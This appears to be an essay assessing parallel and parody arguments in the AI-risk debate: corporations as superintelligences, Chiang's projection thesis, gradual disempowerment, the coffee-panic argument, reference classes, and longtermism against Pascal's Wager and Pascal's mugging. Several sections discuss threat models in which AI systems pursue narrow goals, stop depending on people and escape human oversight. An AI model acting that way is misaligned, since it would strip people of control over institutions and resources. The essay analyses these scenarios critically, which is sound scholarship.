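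The comparison also weakens the evidence from corporations. Governments would not let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, and might act against one that threatened to become a rival. Companies may have been fairly safe because something stronger was watching them, but the most powerful AI systems might have nothing stronger above them. However, a reader of the post noted that governments are supposed to answer to their citizens, whereas companies answer to their shareholders, which is a difference in governments' favour.

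### Accepting that corporations are dangerous

Like Wilson's argument about contraception, Grace's parody has no force against someone who accepts its conclusion. Suppose two people agree that Grace's arguments about AI and corporations are equally strong. One thinks the chance that corporations will destroy humanity is one in a million, so she has to admit that this kind of argument can badly mislead her. The other thinks the chance is one in five, so the parody gives him no reason to revise his views.

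A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* predicted that some people who are terrified of AI would say corporations frighten them almost as much. The commenter suggested that these people could then study the risks from all large and powerful systems, including very big companies. Another commenter mentioned Joel Bakan's book *The Corporation*, which compares corporations to psychopaths. The book came out in 2003, so a reader persuaded by it did not adopt its view to rescue an argument about AI.

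But accepting the parallel conclusion requires more than believing, as many people do, that companies pollute rivers, mislead customers and corrupt politicians. Grace's conclusion is that corporations will probably make the future about as bad as an empty universe. Someone who holds only the milder view still finds her conclusion absurd, and still has to say where the parallel fails.

Some of Grace's readers said that corporations may well destroy humanity, because they are building the most advanced AI. One said that a person who warned 500 years ago that corporations would lead to the destruction of life on Earth would now seem to have been right. This reply is consistent, but it makes the danger of corporations depend on the danger of AI, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that AI is dangerous. It also changes the parallel argument, in which corporations take over through their own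 abilities.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, said that humans cannot combine into superintelligent corporations, but that if they could, we would need to give those corporations good values. On this view, the argument applies to any system that is capable enough, and existing companies are not capable enough. Soares therefore does not have to believe that existing companies will destroy the world, but he has to show that AI can reach a level of capability that organisations of humans cannot.

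Jenner and Treutlein also accept part of the conclusion. They think economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long term, but much more slowly than progress in AI could. This difference in speed is relevant because lawmakers have time to notice and respond to a danger that takes a century to develop.

The reader who proposed the parody about soldiers was less worried, because most people are much better off than they would have been in the Stone Age, even though companies and states already outsmart them and clever advertising sometimes gets them to buy useless things. The answer was that this trend could reverse. Profit is an imperfect measure of what people want, and pursuing it may improve their lives up to a point and damage them beyond it. If so, we can't infer from the good record of companies what would happen if something much more capable pursued profit. We can't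 conclude that things would go badly either, because nobody knows where that point is.

### Chiang and Alexander

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also thinks corporations are dangerous, but he uses the comparison to dismiss the fear of AI. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and decides to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says technologists have created "a devil in their own image", and suggests they find it believable because they know companies that grow as fast as they can, crush their competitors and ignore the consequences.

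Grace tests whether an argument is good, whereas Chiang explains why people believe its conclusion. Such an explanation does not show that the belief is false, since people can fear a real burglar because they have stolen things themselves. Chiang therefore needs other reasons to think the danger is unreal, and gives two main ones.

One objection is that nobody has defined superintelligence clearly, so we could just as well imagine a kind genie or a mathematician who proves theorems all day. But a reader of Alexander's reply pointed out that even if an AI could take almost any form, the safe forms could still be unlikely.

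The other reason is that an AI intelligent enough to take over the world should be able to ask itself whether doing so is a good idea, as most adults can. Chiang calls this ability insight. His comparison with corporations weakens this reason, because he says that the people who run them presumably have insight but that capitalism does not reward them for using it. A company can therefore do harm even when many of its employees understand that harm.

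Scott Alexander made this point in his 2018 reply to Chiang, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on Slate Star Codex. Facebook, he wrote, "knows" that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, because its employees know it, but it has no incentive to act on this. He classes corporations and future AI systems as non-human optimisers, which pursue a target such as money and ignore most of what humans value. If people who fear AI are right about how such systems behave, we should expect AI to resemble corporations in some ways. The resemblance therefore supports the fear, if anything, rather than making it absurd.

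Alexander adds parodies of his own. In one, fusion power plants would work much as stars do, so stars are the real fusion power plants, and therefore nobody will ever build one on Earth. In another, Hollywood celebrities campaign against global warming, and Hollywood has a serious sexual harassment problem, so harassment is the real problem, and global warming is only a projection of the celebrities' guilt.

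Alexander's parody about stars applies only if Chiang infers that AI is harmless from its resemblance to corporations. Several of Alexander's readers thought Chiang made no such inference. They thought he was writing about capitalism and using the billionaires' fears to describe it, and that he needed only the resemblance to do so. But Chiang also writes that the fears are probably genuine and that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", then explains them as projection. Alexander's parody is a fair answer to that part of the essay.

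The Hollywood parody is more obviously weak because climate scientists have strong evidence that does not depend on celebrities' feelings. Alexander expects this objection and replies that being already convinced about global warming is the *only* difference. Chiang could answer that it is the difference that matters, because we look for a psychological explanation of a belief when the believers' evidence is too weak to explain it.

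That answer would require Chiang to examine the evidence first, and his essay does so only briefly. Alexander, a psychiatrist, describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children and decide that she must unconsciously hate them herself. They later learn that the husband was abusing the children. Alexander also disputes the premise that the worry came from Silicon Valley. He traces it to Bostrom at Oxford and to Yudkowsky, and says that technology billionaires took it up later.

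Grace and Alexander can both be right about corporations. Companies' behaviour is some evidence that a system can pursue a narrow goal even when its parts know better, which supports the second step of the argument about AI. It is also evidence that humanity can survive such systems when they are as powerful as companies are now. We can't infer from either observation what would happen if the system no longer needed people.

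### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Chiang mentions in passing that corporations do not operate autonomously. Kulveit and colleagues make this dependence on people central to an argument about AI. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions roughly in line with what they want. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without intending to, because economies and states cannot function without human work and cooperation.

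In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. Companies sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. States likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI replaced people in these roles, institutions would have much less reason to provide what humans want. This could happen even if no AI system planned to seize power, since companies that insisted on human oversight might lose to competitors that did not.

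This suggests that Grace's outline is missing the premise that the systems will not depend on people. That premise is false of today's corporations, so a defender who adds it can reject the parallel conclusion without inventing a special rule for AI. It also has some independent support. Rentier states live mainly on income such as oil revenue, so they need their citizens' taxes less, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments that can be less responsive.

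The evidence from rentier states is limited because these states still need human soldiers and officials, and being less responsive to citizens is much less severe than destroying them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a society whose institutions did not rely on people, so their conclusion goes well beyond the examples. Institutions can also seriously harm the people they depend on. The tobacco industry needed its customers, yet it spent decades influencing governments and public opinion to protect its sales.

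Independence alone isn't dangerous either, since a solar-powered weather buoy can work for years without help and threatens nobody. The third step also requires the systems to be too powerful for people to stop, which is the difference Jenner and Treutlein emphasise. A defender of the argument needs both premises, because a powerful system that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, and a weak system can do little harm even if it doesn't need them.

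With both premises added, the argument no longer distinguishes AI from corporations. It would apply as much to a company whose staff, managers and customers were all AI systems as to a single machine, because neither would need people. A defender can therefore accept Grace's parallel conclusion for some future companies while rejecting it for present ones. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how far this shift from people to AI has gone, using indicators such as labour's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

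The new premise raises a problem of timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. As long as AI depends on human engineers, miners and power-station workers, anything that badly harms those people will also slow AI down. The worst outcome can happen only if AI stops needing people before its effects on them become severe.

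Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome that avoids this difficulty, in which people stay prosperous but gradually lose their say over what the economy produces. They consider even this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards the future it wanted. But this outcome is not obviously as bad as an empty universe, so a defender who relies on it has to weaken the second step of Grace's argument or explain why losing control would be that bad.

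## Past panics about coffee as an argument against AI risk

Grace used a parallel argument to question the case for AI catastrophe. In 2024, Scott Alexander, who had defended the fear of AI against Chiang, used one against a popular argument for dismissing that fear. The argument is that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be harmless, so the fear of AI is mistaken too.

### The argument and its strongest form

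Around New Year 2024, the writer Daniel Jeffries posted a history of the backlash against coffee and compared it to today's battles over AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared it with the comment "Who knew that coffee destroyed the fabric of society". Neighbouring entries in *Yann LeCun Tweets*, a collection of his posts, mock other old fears, such as a 1910 newspaper's claim that free public libraries were almost as much of a menace as opium joints and a 1955 suggestion that abolishing the typewriter would lessen the threat of war.

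LeCun had given a longer list in the 2023 Munk Debate on AI: Socrates thought writing would damage people's memories, the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and people once said passengers on a train going 50 km/h wouldn't be able to breathe. When his opponent Yoshua Bengio said AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers 50 years earlier. He still reasons from past technologies. *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him saying there is "nothing qualitatively different" about the current revolution, although he was talking about jobs.

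A story about coffee alone is weak evidence about AI, but it could be one example in a better argument:

1. Most alarms about new technologies turn out to be false or greatly exaggerated.
2. The fear of an AI catastrophe is an alarm about a new technology.
3. Therefore, the fear of an AI catastrophe is probably false or greatly exaggerated.

This argument is not valid, but it is a reasonable way to form a first estimate. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a version closer to fears about AI because it covers only predictions that civilisation would collapse. People expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and so far none of them has. The essay grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which we should evaluate separately from the trend.

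If the argument is restricted to alarms about the end of the world, nobody would be left to record one that came true. Suppose each of ten alarms had a 10% chance of coming true. About 35% of civilisations would survive all ten, and in every surviving civilisation's records, all the alarms would have been false. Such a record is still more likely if the alarms were baseless, but people disagree about how much survivors can infer from their own survival. Disasters that kill only some people don't raise this problem, since the survivors can count them.

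### Halibut

Alexander could not see how a story about coffee was meant to show anything about AI, so he changed its subject.

| | Coffee | Halibut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone thought that coffee would cause serious problems. | Someone thought that halibut were not fish. |
| 2 | That person was wrong. | That person was wrong. |
| 3 | So AI will not cause serious problems. | So AI is a fish. |

If the three lines about coffee are the whole argument, the parody refutes it, because one person's mistake about one thing does not show that someone else is mistaken about another. But people who mention coffee usually expect their listeners to think of similar cases, so their argument has an unstated premise that alarms are usually wrong, which may be true. To make the halibut argument parallel to this stronger version, Alexander would need the premise that people who deny that something is a fish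 are usually wrong. That is plainly false, because nearly all such denials are true, including those about whales and jellyfish.

Alexander considers this defence himself. He says the story about coffee may remind people of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and so of how often fears come to nothing. He replies that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol, global warming and the painkiller OxyContin until these had already done great harm. To use the panics as evidence, one would have to show that groundless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks that nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible to show, but he admits that requiring this kind of evidence would rule out more than 90% of ordinary debate.

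Only some of the items on Alexander's list count against the argument. The argument's first premise is about what happens after people raise an alarm, so a danger that nobody noticed in advance is irrelevant to it. If scientists warned about global warming for decades and few people warned about OxyContin, global warming is the better example for him.

### Hand-picked cases and fair samples

A small example shows why it matters how someone found the case of coffee. Suppose that either 80% or 20% of all past alarms were false, and that we consider both equally likely. If the alarm about AI is typical, the chance that it is false is 50%.

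- Someone searches the archives for a false alarm and shows us coffee. There would be false alarms to find in either case, so the chance stays at 50%. Ten examples found in this way would not change it either.
- Someone picks one past alarm at random, and it turns out to be false. This result is four times as likely if 80% of alarms were false, so we should now be 80% confident of that. The chance that the alarm about AI is false rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.
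- Someone picks ten at random, and eight turn out to be false. This is 4^6 = 4,096 times as likely if 80% of alarms were false, so the chance that the alarm about AI is false is now almost exactly 80%.

Alexander makes a similar point about the war in Ukraine. If a hundred factors matter in a war, and someone looking for reasons to expect a Russian victory tells us that Russia has good tanks, we learn only that Russia is ahead in at least one factor. We would learn slightly more if the speaker had come across that fact by chance. Alexander adds that even a randomly chosen past alarm would not mean much, because we have far more direct evidence about whether particular things are dangerous.

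The examples in this debate are mostly hand-picked. During the Munk Debate, LeCun referred his audience to Pessimists Archive, a website of old newspaper clippings. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that its history of panics makes the pattern "vividly clear", and the AI researcher Andrew Ng praised it for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations". A collection of alarms about things that turned out to be beneficial can't show how often alarms are false. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum called this survivorship bias. Lists of foolish fears leave out airships because the people who warned that they were too dangerous for mass transport were right.

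Researchers have tried to count false alarms in the regulation of health and environmental hazards. Critics of the precautionary principle, which roughly allows governments to restrict something before it is proven harmful, say it leads to many needless restrictions. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 supposed false alarms from the literature and expert interviews. They concluded that only four met their definition.

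Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt but objected that its criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The study's finding suggests that lists of supposed false alarms are less reliable than they look. Even if Cox is wrong, the result does not mean that 84 of every 88 alarms are true, because the sample contained only cases that somebody had already called false alarms.

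*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter on the same subject by Hansen and Tickner, appeared in a series of reports called *Late lessons from early warnings*. Most of the cases in that series are early warnings that nobody acted on. The series was compiled to find neglected warnings, so, like a collection of foolish warnings, it is not a random sample.

### Whether the old fears were wrong

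Counting false alarms also requires deciding which alarms were false, and this is hard even for coffee. Alexander points out in a footnote that kings and queens feared people would plan revolutions in coffee houses. People did, and he thinks this contributed to both the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

In October 2025, the blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, extended this point to the other standard examples. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people less able to recite epic poems from memory, as Socrates had feared. Algon33 also claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The essay accepts that the critics got many details wrong. It also accepts that the benefits of books, looms and coffee shops outweighed the harm, but adds that this is a modern judgement and that people in the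 past might think our lives much poorer than theirs.

The essay gives no evidence for its claim about television, and "destroyed" is surely too strong. But the essay does show that an alarm can be right about an effect and wrong about how much the effect matters. If we count such alarms as true, the first premise of the coffee argument becomes doubtful. If we count them as false because the technology was worth having anyway, the premise is safer but less relevant to extinction. A society can decide that cheap cloth was worth the loss of weavers' jobs, but if an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to enjoy its benefits.

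Readers of the essay objected that it was as selective as the argument it criticised. One listed predictions that failed, such as that *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead to Satanism and that the Rapture would take place the previous month. This reader thought that sceptics about AI risk claim only that people are biased towards expecting catastrophe, not that innovation never does harm, and that testing this claim would take unbiased data. Another reader said that fears of moral decline often come true in some form, but that fears of an apocalypse have not in modern times. The essay set out to discuss the fear of an AI apocalypse, but its examples are fears of moral or social decline.

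The readers also disagreed about the Y2K bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong. One reader counted this as a false alarm, while others replied that programmers had prevented the failures by repairing the software. Countries that made less effort reportedly had few problems too, but they may have had fewer old computers or bought software already repaired elsewhere. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, counting it as false makes later warnings look less credible than they should.

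### Which alarms resemble the one about AI

A fair count would still have to cover alarms comparable to the one about AI. Several of Alexander's readers took the coffee argument to mean that experts have been wrong before and may be wrong again. Others answered that the opponents of coffee were mostly rulers and sellers of alcohol, not experts on coffee. One reader thought the comparison works for high-status people who know little about AI, but not for researchers such as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. A closer parallel would be the Manhattan Project scientists who warned that nuclear weapons might lead to human extinction. Their warning has not come true, but few people consider it foolish.

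Another contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum investigated an investor's remark that people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world. Victorian doctors warned that the jolting of trains might drive passengers insane, but the contributor found no credible prediction that either technology would destroy humanity. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some members of the public feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists agreed that the collider was safe, whereas there is no such agreement about AI.

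marcel2, in *marcel2's quick takes*, asked several people in AI safety whether anyone had compiled a dataset of past predictions of technological doom, and heard of none. The post suggests paying researchers up to $20,000 to make one. They would record whether the people warning about a technology were also building it, and whether the warning could have survived scrutiny at the time. Such a dataset would help, but the number of cases shrinks as the comparison gets closer. Hundreds of alarms resemble the one about AI in concerning something new, but very few involve leading experts who thought that their own field might cause human extinction. A success rate based on two or three cases would tell us little.

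Another way to choose the class is to ask who benefits. One of Alexander's readers proposed that most threats don't materialise if the people who publicise them stand to gain. LeCun applies a similar rule to company bosses who predict mass unemployment. According to Angelo, he told Axios that these bosses have an interest in exaggerating the power of their products. The rule may be sensible for salesmen, but it doesn't cover academics who sell no AI. People can also have an interest in playing down a threat, and LeCun worked for a company that develops AI when he made fun of the fears about coffee.

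One reader, a teacher, criticised the coffee argument by comparing it to quoting Plato's complaints about the young in order to dismiss present ones. Another reader agreed with the criticism but thought that the Plato quotation (which others said was fake) could be part of a better argument, though not one this reader endorsed. Perhaps older people complain about the young in every century, whatever the young are like, so their complaints are not evidence of decline. A defender of the coffee argument could similarly say that if people become alarmed about every new technology, their alarm about AI is not evidence either way about whether it is dangerous. That would be a reason to ignore the alarm but not to think that AI is safe, so we would still have to examine the arguments behind the alarm.

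### Rutherford and Szilard

Alexander then looked for the same mistake on his own side. Russell, who warns about the dangers of AI, tells a story in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had liked the story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. He now restated it as a hostile critic might, as an argument that superintelligent AI is possible because at least one other thing was possible.

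Alexander concedes that this looks no better than the argument about coffee. We can't persuade someone that they have a good chance of winning the lottery by telling them about a winner. Many things that experts declared impossible, such as perpetual motion machines, really are impossible. A single case can refute only someone who is absolutely certain, and few people are. He ends by admitting that he still doesn't understand why people find such arguments convincing, and asks readers to tell him if he ever makes one.

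He may concede too much, because the two stories usually support conclusions of different strength. A single counterexample refutes a general rule, so Rutherford's mistake refutes the rule that whatever a great physicist calls impossible is impossible, and the coffee panics refute the rule that whatever many people fear is dangerous. Both arguments are good when used this way. They fail when someone infers from them that superintelligent AI is likely or that AI is safe, because those conclusions depend on how often such judgements are wrong.

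### Cowen on uncertainty

Alexander had answered a related argument a year earlier. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI either. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and concluded that we should go ahead. In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander summarises this as the claim that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore everything will be fine.

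His parallel case is an alien starship 100 miles long that astronomers see approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless. The case shows that we can't infer safety from uncertainty alone. However, Cowen also says that going ahead with fire was good on balance, and we have no similar record of alien visits. The starship case therefore leaves out a class of past cases, as the halibut case did.

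Alexander separately considers what someone might argue from the historical record, that none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, so the rate at which inventions do so is about 0%. He replies that about a dozen times a species gave rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and was wiped out by it, so the rate for more intelligent successors is about 100%. His second figure is doubtful, because an ancestral species can also disappear by gradually evolving into its successor. But his point is that AI belongs to both classes, and Cowen has not argued for using one over the other. Users of the forum LessWrong call such exchanges "reference class tennis".

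Alexander also considers whether Cowen means that extinction is only one of many possible futures. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders looking for uranium, or long dead. If we listed 100 possibilities and treated them as equally likely, the chance of the aliens killing us would be 1%, and we could lower it further by listing more. The principle of indifference had the same problem with dice and cubes.

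Last, he considers the possibility that we should treat a danger as non-existent until someone proves it. He compares this to the beginning of the coronavirus pandemic, when, as he tells it, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans. There was also no evidence that it couldn't, because nobody had studied the question yet, and the virus did spread between humans.

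Alexander thinks that someone completely uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made of invented words. This rule fails for the same reason as an even split among Moonie's options, since it would give a 50% chance each to the aliens being mainly scientists, mainly missionaries and mainly traders. Alexander asks Cowen to make a specific case for whatever probability Cowen has in mind. Alexander's own estimate of a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction also needs a specific case, and the essay does not give one.

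## Longtermism, Pascal's Wager and Pascal's mugger

Some philosophers argue that even a risk of human extinction far below Alexander's 33% would justify great effort, because an enormous number of people could live if humanity survives. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, we should believe in God for the sake of heaven, or hand our money to any stranger who promises a big enough reward.

### The case for strong longtermism

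Longtermism is roughly the view that making the far future go well should be one of our main concerns. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the stronger view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. By the far future they mean everything from about 100 years from now. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, published a later version of the paper. In outline, the argument is:

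1. The expected number of future people is vast.
2. We can do things now that slightly improve the chance that these people will exist and live well.
3. Even a slight improvement in that chance has a much higher expected value than the best ways of helping people over the next century.
4. Therefore, in our most important decisions, the best options are those that are best for the far future.

If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species, and ten billion people live in each century, there will be 10^14 future people. If humanity settles the Milky Way, there could be 10^36. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy adds 10^24 people to the expected number. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate and think that any reasonable figure is at least that high. To avoid relying entirely on speculation about space travel, they repeat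 the calculation with 10^18 and 10^14.

Extinction is permanent, so anything that prevents it affects every later century. This supports the second step, even though the effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable.

Greaves and MacAskill compare several ways to spend $100. Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. So $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000, and $100 reduces it by one in a trillion. With 10^24 future people, that is worth 10^24 × 10^-12 = 10^12 lives.

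| Lives saved per $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding dangerous asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI safety beats bednets on every estimate of the population, and it is also the cause with the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence of what AI safety work achieves. Their 0.1% figure for the risk of AI catastrophe is lower than most experts' estimates. Grace, who reconstructed the argument for AI catastrophe, had earlier surveyed 352 AI researchers, and their median estimate of the risk was 5%. But nobody has run anything comparable to the bednet trials to find out what $1 billion spent on AI safety would prevent.

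The argument also assumes that a benefit matters equally whenever it occurs. If we valued each year's benefits 1% less than the previous year's, about 63% of the value of an endless, steady stream of benefits would fall within the first 100 years. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument would then fail but report that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting.

Greaves and MacAskill use a parallel argument of their own against one objection. What we do about AI will change which people are born, so those people could not have been better off if we had acted differently. Some philosophers conclude that we owe them less. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning risks proving too much, because climate policy also changes who is born, and governments clearly ought to act on climate change.

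They give a similar reply to people who think that tiny benefits to many individuals create no duty. A Briton who fought in the Second World War would have made only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, but may still have had a duty to fight. In a footnote, they concede that the cases may differ in a relevant way, because the Briton did not have to give up a chance to save many identified people, whereas someone who funds AI safety instead of bednets arguably does.

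### Pascal's Wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal set out his Wager in the *Pensées*, published posthumously in 1670. He thought reason cannot settle whether God exists, but we still have to live as believers or unbelievers. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness. If not, they lose only some worldly pleasures. Any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so belief is the better bet however unlikely God's existence is.

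Longtermists also recommend making a modest sacrifice for a small chance of an enormous benefit. Whether the comparison with Pascal's Wager refutes longtermism depends on whether longtermism has the same faults.

One fault in Pascal's wager comes from its infinite reward. Suppose someone decides to toss a coin and become a believer only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as believing straight away. So does a plan to believe only after winning the lottery. Pascal's calculation therefore gives no reason to prefer believing now to either plan. Longtermism avoids this problem as long as its numbers are finite, because a donor who tosses a coin to decide whether to fund AI safety then halves the expected benefit.

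Another fault is that Pascal considers only one god. A different god might punish people for believing in Pascal's, and if such a god is equally likely to exist, the two possibilities cancel out. Similarly, a longtermist's attempt to prevent a catastrophe might cause one. For example, AI safety research could make AI systems more useful and so lead companies to build dangerous ones sooner.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be too pessimistic to think that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. This reply is reasonable, and very good for asteroids, since looking for them doesn't make them more likely to hit us. However, the size of the future multiplies harm as well as benefit. If $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of causing it, a $100 donation still saves an expected 100 billion lives on the main estimate. If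 we swap those two probabilities, the same donation causes the expected loss of 100 billion lives. A larger future population makes it more important to know which probability is higher, but doesn't help us find out.

Greaves and MacAskill describe how longtermists in the Middle Ages might have gone wrong. Those longtermists would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution, and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can only act on what we know now, and can allow for possibilities we haven't thought of. This may show that the medieval longtermists were rational, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether a donation will do good.

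The Wager's third fault is that evidence makes no difference to its conclusion, which is the same whether God's existence has a probability of one half or one in a trillion. In longtermism, halving the probability halves the expected value, so evidence matters in principle. Whether it matters in practice depends on the future population we assume. Spending $1 billion on bednets saves about 250,000 lives. With 10^14 future people, $1 billion of AI safety work matches this if it reduces the risk of extinction by one in 400 million. With 10^24, the main estimate, it only has to reduce the risk by one in four quintillion (4 × 10^18), and it is hard to imagine a study that could show the effect was smaller. On that estimate, longtermism comes close to sharing the Wager's fault.

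### The mugger

Eliezer Yudkowsky invented a version of the Wager without infinite rewards in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to make paying worthwhile.

Yudkowsky worried that very large numbers can have very short descriptions. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With one more arrow, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. A common way to make Occam's razor precise is to give lower probabilities to hypotheses whose shortest descriptions are longer, for example by halving the probability for each extra binary digit. Adding an arrow makes the description only slightly longer, so the probability falls by a modest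 factor while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger one. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the idea into a dialogue. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal values the money in the wallet at one happy day of life, and thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion (10^16) chance that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises. An offer of ten quadrillion extra happy days would therefore be exactly fair. If the mugger offers a hundred times as many, Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one. The mugger assures him that no infinite values are involved, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

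Several premises of the mugger's argument do not carry over to longtermism. The mugger chooses the reward after hearing the probability, so he can always make it large enough, whereas the number of habitable planets does not depend on our estimates of the risk from AI. Also, anyone can promise anything, so a larger promise should make us more suspicious. If every tenfold increase in the reward made Pascal at least ten times less confident that he would receive it, no larger promise would be worth more than the first. Yudkowsky's point about short descriptions is that the usual version of Occam's razor does not guarantee this.

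Some philosophers answer the mugger as critics answered Pascal's Wager. For all Pascal knows, someone else with magical powers will reward him for keeping his wallet. The reward that the mugger describes is more noticeable because someone has mentioned it, but it may not be more likely. This answer works less well for asteroids, because astronomers have a specific reason to think that detecting one would help us survive.

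Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes some of these differences. Its mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint of beer. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future, rather than to magic, and to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect that future. Suppose that buying a $5 pint has a 10^-20 chance of preventing extinction, perhaps because it puts a researcher in a good mood on the right day. If there would be 10^24 future people, buying the pint saves 10,000 lives in expectation.

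A longtermist can refuse, because by Greaves and MacAskill's figures $5 of AI safety work is worth 50 billion lives. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people who work on existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities, because some ways to reduce the risk have a moderate chance of working and are a better use of the money than any long shot. But this reply only shows that the pint is a worse purchase than AI safety. By the same calculation, the pint is still eight million times as good as spending the $5 on bednets, which few people will believe.

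### Changing the numbers

In 2020, the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani criticised an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. The draft assumed a quadrillion (10^15) future lives and imagined a philanthropist called Shivani with $10,000 to give. Her money would save about three lives if spent on bednets. It would be worth 100 lives if spent on reducing the risk of a repressive world government, and 100,000 if spent on AI safety.

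Masrani objected that the figure for bednets comes from careful measurement, whereas the other two come from numbers the authors made up. He argued that if we can choose both the probability and the value of an outcome, we can use the same reasoning to cancel funding for any charity. We could even cancel funding for work on existential risks by inventing "super x-risks" with still more at stake.

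It is easy to see how a larger population can make up for a smaller probability.

| Expected future people | Reduction in risk from $1 billion | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 10^18 | 1 in a billion | 100 |
| 10^24 | 1 in a quadrillion | 100 |

The money reduces the risk ten billion times less in the last row than in the first, but the result is the same. So if a critic persuades a longtermist that AI safety work is far less effective than she thought, she can keep her conclusion by adopting a larger estimate of the population.

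The numbers are not quite as flexible as Masrani suggests. He says that Shivani could have kept buying bednets if the draft had assumed only ten trillion (10^13) future lives. That is true of the world government case, where the estimate would fall from 100 lives to one, below the three for bednets. But AI safety would still be worth 1,000 lives.

He also calls the argument unfalsifiable, because there are no data to constrain it. Greaves and MacAskill do give numbers under which it would fail. Suppose that there will be only 10^14 future people, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would reduce that chance by a relative 0.001%. Then $100 would save an expected 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They think it would be unreasonable to hold all three assumptions, but admit that this is contentious. With 10^24 future people, however, the same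 pessimistic figures for AI imply that $100 would save ten million lives. Masrani's objection is therefore much stronger against the main estimate of future people than against the smallest one, because with the smallest one, disagreements about AI can still change the result.

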